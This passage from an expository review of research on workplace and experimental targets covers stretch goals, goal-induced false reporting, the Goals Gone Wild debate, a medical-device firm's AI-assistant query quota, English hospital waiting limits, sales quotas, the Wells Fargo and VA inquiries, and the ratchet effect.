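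Whether this makes stretch goals bad for a group depends on how one measures the group's outcome. The researchers compared means of the logarithm of profit, which reduces the influence of a few very large successes, but someone who owned all the airlines would care about total profit. In the second study, mean profit was $213 million higher with stretch goals, a difference a little over twice its standard error. That estimate depends heavily on a few of the 30 students with stretch goals, and the first study had no comparable gap. But the results do not rule out a benefit for an investor with many firms, and Gary and colleagues accept that stretch goals may suit venture capital, where a few big successes can pay for the rest. A family with all its money in one business would have more reason to prefer the moderate goal.

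Many participants also gave up on the stretch goal. The students rated their commitment before each round. Before the first, the two groups scored similarly, at 5.4 with stretch goals and 5.8 with moderate ones. By the third, commitment had fallen to 4.0 with stretch goals and risen slightly to 6.1 with moderate ones.

To estimate what participants were really aiming for, Gary and colleagues used the formula

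aspiration = C × assigned goal + (1 − C) × past profit,

where C is commitment, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone with a commitment of 0.4, an assigned goal of $820 million and a past profit of $185 million would aim for about $439 million. On average, the estimated aspiration was 47% below the assigned goal for students with stretch goals and 18% below it for those with moderate goals. The formula resembles the updating rule in the simulations of aspiration learning, but here it estimates an aspiration that nobody asked the participants to state.

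Students with stretch goals said they were more willing to take risks, and they more often changed a decision by over 30% from one quarter to the next. Gary and colleagues describe two common outcomes for those who missed their goals. Some accepted their current profit as good enough. Others came close to bankruptcy, stopped trying new strategies and concentrated on survival, which often left them stuck with low profits. Assigning a very high target thus turned many people into satisficers with a lower standard of their own, but some took costly risks first.

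These experiments provide good evidence about the effect of a target's height, because the researchers kept the metric the same and assigned the goals at random. But the airlines did not affect one another, so the experiments cannot show whether ambitious targets lead people to harm their colleagues. They also compared only two goal levels, and neither study had a group told simply to maximise profit.

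### Unmet goals and false reports

People who miss a target can also claim to have reached it. Schweitzer and colleagues tested this with 154 students, who had one minute in each of seven rounds to make words from seven letters. One group was told to do its best. A second had a goal of nine words per round, which only the top tenth of participants in a pilot study had reached. A third had the same goal and earned $2 for each round in which they met it.

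Afterwards, the students checked their own words with a dictionary and reported whether they had made at least nine in each round. Those with the $2 reward paid themselves from an envelope of cash. The experimenters left the room, and the students put their words and their reports in separate sealed boxes. Without telling the students, the experimenters had given each person a different set of letters in an extra round, so they could match the words to the reports without identifying anyone.

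| Instructions | Average valid words per round | Rounds with nine or more words | Rounds reported as nine or more | Students who overstated at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 5.46 | 12.0% | 13.5% | 10.5% |
| Goal of nine | 5.83 | 13.0% | 17.7% | 22.7% |
| Goal of nine with a $2 reward | 6.17 | 24.3% | 33.3% | 30.2% |

The goal without a reward raised the reported success rate by about 4 percentage points and the true rate by 1 point. With the reward, the reported rate rose by about 20 points and the true rate by about 12. The small differences in the average number of valid words could have been due to chance, though Schweitzer and colleagues point out that a one-minute limit gives extra persistence little time to help.

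Students were most likely to overstate their results when they had just missed the goal. When they had made exactly eight words, they claimed nine or more in 4 of 27 cases if told to do their best, in 10 of 29 cases with the goal alone, and in 16 of 33 cases with the reward. Careless counting cannot easily explain this pattern, because careless students should have understated their results about as often as they overstated them, and only the group told to do their best did so.

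Money did not fully explain the false reports either, since the goal increased them even without a reward, and the further increase with the reward was not statistically reliable. Anyone could have emptied the envelope, but only one student took money for a round that they had reported as a failure. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that people get some satisfaction from claiming to have reached a goal, and can justify a small lie to themselves more easily than a large one. *Motivated to disengage*, a later paper on goal commitment and cheating, argues that research on the subject has relied too much on rewards as an explanation, and instead examines moral disengagement, in which people stop applying their usual moral standards to what they are doing. In the word experiment, however, students who overstated their results were no more committed to the goal than those who did not.

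This experiment suggests that setting a good-enough level may not prevent gaming. The students with the open-ended instruction misreported least, and they had nothing to gain by reporting eight words as nine. The others had a reason to overstate their results if they fell short of the threshold. Schweitzer and colleagues did not test a lower threshold. Fewer people would fall short of an easier goal, but the number who just missed it might not drop. The students with goals averaged about six words, so a goal of seven might have produced more near misses than a goal of nine.

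The conditions were also unusually favourable to cheating, because the students believed that nobody could check their reports. Most still reported honestly. Schweitzer and colleagues expect goals to affect honesty less where other people can see what someone has produced.

### The dispute over *Goals Gone Wild*

Two of these researchers, Ordóñez and Schweitzer, soon made a broader case against the routine use of goals. In *Goals Gone Wild* (2009), they and their colleagues accepted that hundreds of studies had found benefits from specific, challenging goals, but argued that managers prescribe such goals too freely and that the features that make goals effective often also cause harm. They compared goal setting to a strong medicine that needs careful prescription and monitoring.

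One of their examples was the Ford Pinto, a small car that Ford's management wanted to weigh less than 2,000 pounds and cost less than $2,000. According to CBS News, the designers met both limits partly by putting the fuel tank in a vulnerable place, and cars exploded when other vehicles hit them from behind.

Locke and Latham replied in the same journal with an article whose title asked whether the critics had "abandoned good scholarship". They objected that the case rested largely on anecdotes and selected "war stories" instead of systematic research. They responded to the evidence from the word experiment with "fair enough, but is this a typical finding?" They also pointed out that they had been among the first to warn managers about the dangers of goals. Their own theory predicts better performance from harder goals only if people are committed to the goal, able to reach it and free of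 conflicting goals.

In their rejoinder, *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild*, Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) conceded that the finding was not typical but said that this was their point, since most experiments on goals give participants no opportunity to cheat and so could not have detected cheating. They cited other experiments that linked goals to greater risk-taking and to neglect of other parts of a task. They defended anecdotes as a reason to investigate, but not as proof of cause, and drew an analogy with Vioxx, an arthritis drug that had passed clinical trials before reports of heart attacks began to appear.

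Ordóñez and colleagues added the example of General Motors, which had 28.2% of the American car and light truck market in 2002 and set a goal of 29%. Executives wore pins with the number 29, and the company offered more interest-free loans and deals with no deposit, losing money on the cars it sold. They acknowledge that such a story cannot show that the goal caused the company's later troubles.

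Both company examples are also better evidence about what a target measures than about how high it is set. General Motors wanted to raise its market share by less than one percentage point, but a company can gain market share by giving up profit. Ford's limits on weight and price did not cover safety. Easier targets might have reduced the pressure, but they would not have made market share a better measure of success or added safety to Ford's design brief.

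The stretch-goal results in the airline experiments, published eight years later, need not contradict Locke and Latham's theory. The theory expects harder goals to help only people who stay committed, and many participants did not. But commitment was similar in the two groups at the start and fell among those with the higher goal. A manager therefore cannot rely on checking commitment before raising a target, because raising the target may reduce it. Another of the theory's conditions is that people have no conflicting goals. Individual goals in a group can violate this condition when a member wants to help colleagues but also has to maximise a personal count.

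Latham and Locke (2009) replied again in *Science and Ethics*, asking in the subtitle what should count as evidence against goal setting. The word experiment is stronger evidence than either company story because it had random assignment and a comparison group. It shows that goals can cause false reports, but not how often they do at work. Ordóñez and colleagues, who describe themselves as mainly laboratory experimenters, accept that laboratories are poor places to measure how strong an effect is in a real organisation, because the experimenter decides how strong the temptation is.

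## Field studies of organisations that raised or lowered individual targets

Workplace targets last for months or years, so people have time to find ways around them, and their pay or job may depend on them. Researchers can rarely assign such targets at random, but organisations sometimes change a target for some members before others. Researchers can then use the members who keep the old target to estimate what would have happened without the change.

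### A usage quota that a company cut in half

Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied a large medical-device company in China. In March 2025 it gave about 5,000 employees outside production an AI assistant that could search technical documents, customer records and regulatory material. Only 14.8% of the employees tried it in the first month. The company then required all these employees to send at least 200 queries each per month. It gave employees a formal warning the first time they missed this target, and fined them about 2% of average monthly pay if they missed it repeatedly.

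The quota got people to try the tool. By the end of April, 46% of employees had used it at least once, and by the end of June, 59% had. Every branch received the quota at the same time, so there was no comparison group, but such a sharp rise right after the announcement is hard to explain otherwise. A quota of 100 might have worked just as well at that stage.

Many employees did what the quota required and little more. Among those who used the assistant in a given month, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220, a clustering at the threshold that economists call bunching. Employees also rushed to finish before the deadline. Each of the last working days of the month accounted for 7–8% of that month's queries, compared with about 3% for a day in the first half. Gong and colleagues used a language model to classify whether each query related to the employee's work, and its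 classifications agreed closely with those of human readers on a sample of 1,000. They found that 31% of queries were either unrelated to the employee's work or exact repeats of a query the same employee had sent that month.

In July, headquarters lowered the quota from 200 to 100 because branches reported that meeting it took too much time. Headquarters had not looked at what employees were asking. It announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, so some branches applied the new quota at once and others waited for confirmation. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 switched in July, eight switched later in the year, and 15 still enforced the old quota in December.

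This muddle let the researchers use difference-in-differences. Suppose average use in a branch that switches falls from 100 queries a month to 65, while in a branch that keeps the old quota it falls from 90 to 85. The first branch's fall of 35 includes the effect of anything that reduced use everywhere. Subtracting the second branch's fall of 5 leaves 30 as the effect of the lower quota. The method removes lasting differences between branches, but it assumes that both would have changed by the same amount if neither had switched. Gong and colleagues could not test this assumption directly. They found no sign that use or sales in the switching branches were moving differently before the switch, and neither a branch's size nor its earlier use predicted when it switched.

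| Monthly result per employee | Estimated effect of the lower quota |
|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 (a 30% fall) |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 |
| Other, work-related queries | −2.7 (could be chance) |
| Sales, for sales staff only | +7% |

About 90% of the queries that disappeared were repeated or off-task. The average number of work-related queries changed little because two groups of employees moved in opposite directions. Those who had come close to 200 queries in at least one month under the old quota now sent about 20 fewer work-related ones, while the rest sent about 14 more. The higher quota had therefore led the people who complied with it to make some extra work-related queries. It is hard to tell whether these were worth anything, because a question invented to fill the quota counts as work-related if it mentions a company product and the employee asks it only once.

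The sales figures cover more than 500 people in eight branches, and the gain is plausibly between about 1% and 14%. Everyone in a branch switched together, so the gain is unlikely to come from salespeople taking customers from colleagues in the same branch. The company therefore probably sold more overall.

The cause of the gain is less clear. In the same data, each additional repeated or off-task query in a month was associated with about 0.025% lower sales. Sales staff sent about 28 fewer of these queries under the lower quota, which would explain a gain of only 0.7%. The rest might come from avoiding a rush at the end of the month, from better use of the assistant, or from something else that changed in those branches. Gong and colleagues accept that they cannot separate the possible causes.

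The company changed the target's level but kept the metric, so this is unusually direct evidence that a lower target can work better. But both quotas were good-enough levels, since nobody told employees to send as many queries as possible. Employees also gamed the lower quota. Of those who used the assistant, 11% sent exactly 100 queries, and 18% of all queries were still repeated or off-task. The study covers one company, has individual performance data only for sales staff, and does not identify the best level. Gong and colleagues warn that a quota can also be too low to get people past the initial effort of learning a new tool. Because one employee's queries hardly affect another's work, the results provide little evidence about whether modest targets stop people from harming their colleagues.

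### Stricter limits on hospital waits

In 2000 the government announced that the English health service would cut its longest permitted wait for planned hospital treatment in steps from 18 months to six months by 2005. It published each hospital's waiting times, gave more freedom to managers who did well, and could dismiss those who did badly. Scotland had the same kind of health service but controlled its own policy from 1999. It kept a guarantee of 12 months, with exceptions, and did not publish waits for individual hospitals or link them to managers' jobs.

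Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did ‘targets and terror’ Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, compared England and Scotland using difference-in-differences. They used three sets of data because the countries counted patients differently. Scotland's published figures left out some patients, including those who had postponed treatment or whom doctors considered a low priority. In December 2002, these exclusions removed 28% of the people on the Scottish list.

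| Patients who had waited more than | Extra fall in England, in percentage points | Approximate proportional fall, on the lower estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.1 to 9.3 | 20% |
| 9 months | 4.1 to 7.4 | 35% |
| 12 months | 2.6 to 5.1 | 60% |

The first row matters because the official limit was longer than six months throughout the period. Hospitals that only moved patients from just outside the limit to just inside it would not have reduced the number waiting more than six months. But the hospitals knew a six-month limit was coming and may have been preparing for it.

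Some of the gap came from longer waits in Scotland. Among patients admitted to hospital, the share who had waited more than six months fell by about 2 percentage points in England between 1997 and 2001 and rose by 4 points in Scotland. By 2003 most of the gap came from England, where the share had fallen by almost 9 points. Extra staff also explain part of the improvement. When Propper and colleagues adjusted for staffing, one of their estimates for six-month waits fell from 6.1 points to 3.7 but was still statistically reliable.

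The English policy combined stricter limits with published results and a threat to managers' jobs, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed. Scotland's guarantee suggests that a limit without consequences may do little. Still, the English results are evidence against a general rule that demanding targets backfire. A hospital can shorten waits by treating people sooner, whereas the employees in the Chinese company seem to have run out of useful questions well before 200.

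Hospitals can also report shorter waits without treating patients sooner. Admissions records provide a check, because the authorities did not use them to judge performance and hospitals therefore had less reason to distort them. These records gave much the same estimates as the published figures, which is good evidence that many patients really were treated sooner. But the published English figures put the share of patients waiting more than nine months at about zero when that limit took effect in March 2004, while the share in the admissions records never fell below 4.4%. One reason for the difference is that the published figures reset the waiting time of patients who had turned down or missed an appointment.

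Independent surveys of emergency patients found something similar. In 2002–03, 69% of patients said they were seen within four hours. Bevan and Hood report that two years later the share was 77%, while the official figure was 96%. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, but the same kind of survey showed an improvement, so the gains were probably real but smaller than the official figures implied.

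At one large hospital, managers met the waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. Bevan and Hood report a parliamentary committee's finding that 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result, and think this number is probably too low. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument that rewarding measured work draws attention away from unmeasured work.

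A summary from the British health economics research organisation OHE (2016) describes a follow-up paper that found no loss of quality from the waiting-time targets, measured by death rates and readmissions. These measures cover serious harm across many hospitals, but would miss a patient who went blind at home while waiting for a check-up. Propper and colleagues also caution that shorter waits alone do not prove that patients were better off overall.

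### Sales quotas and the timing of deals

Many companies pay their sales staff according to how much they sell in a quarter. A salesperson who can influence when a customer signs may then earn more by moving a sale from one quarter to another, even though the company sells no more.

Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, studied a leading software vendor whose commission rate could rise with additional sales in a quarter. If the rate were 2% on the first $1 million of quarterly sales and 10% on anything above that, two $1 million deals would earn a salesperson $40,000 if they closed in different quarters and $120,000 if they closed in the same one. The salesperson could therefore gain $80,000 by using a discount, paid for by the company, to persuade one customer to sign early or late. Larkin found that salespeople agreed to much lower prices in quarters when they had a financial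 reason to close a deal. The mispricing cost the vendor 6–8% of its revenue. These salespeople kept going past a good-enough level because the scheme paid them more for doing so.

A fixed bonus for reaching a quota has a different weakness, because further sales earn nothing. In *Bonuses Versus Commissions*, Kishore, Rao and colleagues (2013) compared such bonuses with commissions at a drug company in an emerging market. They persuaded the company to replace its quarterly bonus with a commission in all 458 sales territories. The bonus had been worth about 2.5% of the quota. The new plan lowered the quota by 30% and paid 8.33% of every sale above it. If the old quota was 100, both plans paid 2.5 for sales of exactly 100, but for sales of 120 the old plan still paid 2.5 and the new one paid about 4.2. Both plans used the same metric, so the change comes close to replacing satisficing with maximising.

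Kishore and colleagues estimate that the commission raised sales per person by about 24%. This estimate is uncertain because all the territories switched in the same month, so none could serve as a comparison, and the market had been growing at double-digit rates for years. Before statistical adjustment, average quarterly sales per person were only about 10% higher under the commission.

The evidence on how people behaved near their quota is firmer, because it compares months under the same plan. Under the bonus, sales groups that had already reached their quota sold about 34% less than usual in the last month of the quarter and about 36% more than usual in the month after. They seem to have stopped selling and saved orders for the next quota. Groups that had almost no chance of reaching their quota did the same on a smaller scale. Under the commission, groups that had passed their quota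 sold about 32% more than usual in the last month, with little sign that they had taken those sales from the following quarter.

The company also wanted its staff to visit doctors, which builds long-term demand but brings few immediate sales, whereas visits to pharmacies bring orders. The table shows average daily visits by staff who reached their quota.

| Plan | Doctor visits before quota | Doctor visits after | Pharmacy visits before quota | Pharmacy visits after |
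|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bonus | 8.0 | 13.0 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Commission | 8.5 | 6.9 | 6.3 | 8.5 |

Once staff had earned the bonus, they spent more time on work that the company valued but did not pay for, whereas under the commission they never had a reason to stop chasing orders. This is one of the clearest advantages of a good-enough target in any field study, but it depends on people having time left after they reach the target, and only 14% of staff met their quota under the bonus. The study did not measure what the lost doctor visits cost the company in later years, so it does not show which plan was better overall. Staff also sold separately, even when they shared credit for a territory, so the study does not test whether maximisers interfere with one another.

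### Two inquiries into targets that went wrong

Inquiries can show how pressure to meet a target leads to false results, because investigators can question staff and read internal documents. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) gives the findings of the American bank's independent directors on its retail division. The division set goals for how many products, such as current accounts and credit cards, its employees sold, and generally expected significant growth every year. Some employees sold customers products they did not need, and some opened accounts without permission. The bank dismissed about 5,300 people for breaking its sales rules.

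The directors concluded that the goals had become too high and that managers put severe pressure on staff to meet them. In Los Angeles and Arizona, where the worst practices were concentrated, some senior managers called subordinates several times a day to check on sales. Employees who had broken the rules blamed this pressure more often than the hope of extra pay. Regional leaders had complained that the goals were unrealistic, but the heads of the division preferred to blame individual wrongdoers.

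The directors also examined the share of new accounts that received more than a trivial first deposit, since people seldom put money into an account they did not want. That share fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, as the goals became harder to meet, and rose above 95% by 2016. Allegations of misconduct peaked at the end of 2013 and fell after the bank slowed the growth of its goals. But the bank also began to police its sales more closely around that time, after a newspaper exposed the problem, so the improvement cannot be credited to easier goals alone.

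The number of products sold was also a poor proxy for what the bank wanted, because an unused account counted as much as a useful one. The bank eventually abolished product sales goals in its branches and based its new incentives on customer service, so it changed what it measured instead of just lowering the old targets. The scandal also involved a spillover, since an employee who opened a false account got credit for a sale while the damage to the bank's reputation fell on everyone who worked there.

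Staff at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospital in Phoenix, Arizona, falsified waiting times. The VA's inspector general began an investigation in May 2014. The allegations included a "secret" list that hid how long patients were waiting for primary care, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Administrative Summary of Investigation* (2017). The office's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (August 2014) found that patients had faced barriers to access that harmed the quality of their care. The office had reported earlier that many veterans had waited months for an appointment, partly because of improper scheduling that made the hospital appear to meet its targets.

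A somewhat easier target might not have helped in Phoenix, because a hospital whose patients wait for months would have missed that too. Unlike an honestly missed target, false records also hide a shortage from the people who could send more doctors.

Both inquiries began because something had gone wrong, so neither can show how often demanding targets cause harm. Suppose 1,000 organisations set demanding targets, another 1,000 set modest ones, and 20 in each group falsify their results. Investigators who examined the 20 failures in the first group would find pressure to meet a target in every one, even though demanding targets had not increased the risk. Gary and colleagues made the same objection to stories of companies that succeeded with stretch goals.

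To estimate a failure rate, someone has to check organisations whether or not there has been a scandal. Auditors in England came closer to this in 2002, when they spot-checked 41 hospital trusts, the bodies that run hospitals. Bevan and Hood report that the auditors found reporting errors at 19 trusts and deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three. They also point out that nobody audited the figures systematically. Even a full audit would need a comparison with hospitals that had easier targets, or none.

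### Bunching and the ratchet effect

Results may bunch at a target threshold because people who would have fallen short made an extra effort, because people who would have gone further stopped, or because somebody altered the records. Only the first is the target's intended effect, so bunching alone does not show whether the target worked.

English ambulance services had a target of responding within eight minutes. If crews record their times honestly, the number of responses should decline fairly smoothly from one minute to the next. Inspectors instead found services with a spike at eight minutes and a shortage just after it, which suggested that staff had reclassified slightly late arrivals as on time. Bevan and Hood report that about a third of the services had "corrected" their times in this way. Other services allegedly moved ambulance stations from the countryside into towns, which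 would have changed actual response times, improving the overall figure but making people in rural areas wait longer.

In the Chinese company, the queries showed that much of the bunching came from padding. When branches lowered the quota, the share of active users who met it exactly barely changed, but the share who exceeded it by more than 10% rose from 5% to 25%. More people could exceed the lower quota by using the assistant for as long as it helped them.

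A threshold can also change how people behave if they expect it to move. Suppose a clerk can process 120 files a week and receives a bonus for reaching 100. If the manager sets each new target to the last result, processing 120 files earns nothing extra this week and makes every later bonus harder to get. The clerk is better off stopping at 100, and the manager never learns that 120 was possible. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Bevan and Hood trace it to the Soviet planned economy and quote a saying that a wise factory director met the plan by "105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". They also cite a study that found clear ratchet effects in the British health service's cost targets in the 1990s.

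People whose manager raises their target after they succeed have a reason to hide what they can do, and a group of them may look satisfied at a level well below their ability. Agents that raise their own aspirations after a success, as Simon's satisficers do, don't have this reason.

A manager can avoid the ratchet effect by giving everyone the same target regardless of past results, but people already above the target can then let their performance slip. Basing each person's target on past results keeps the best performers working, but it also gives people a reason to hold back, because good results raise their next target. Bevan and Hood describe this as a trade-off in which limiting one problem tends to worsen the other.

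The English waiting-time limits partly removed the incentive to perform badly. The government announced in advance the steps by which the limit would fall to six months, so a hospital could not earn an easier limit for the next year by performing badly in this one. The gap between England and Scotland generally widened from year to year, which led Propper and colleagues to suggest that the prospect of tighter limits had not discouraged managers. The limit fell to 18 weeks in 2008, according to OHE's *You Don't Always Get What You Want*. However, a fixed schedule requires someone to judge years ahead how far waits can fall. If that judgement is too optimistic, hospitals may face a limit that they can meet only by manipulating their records.

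Managers who set individual targets may also have targets of their own. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, used sales records from 244 companies to study managers who were close to their own quotas. These managers have a personal incentive to keep weak salespeople and lower their quotas, whether or not this is good for the company. Benson estimates that this incentive explains 13–15% of decisions to keep poor performers or adjust their quotas.
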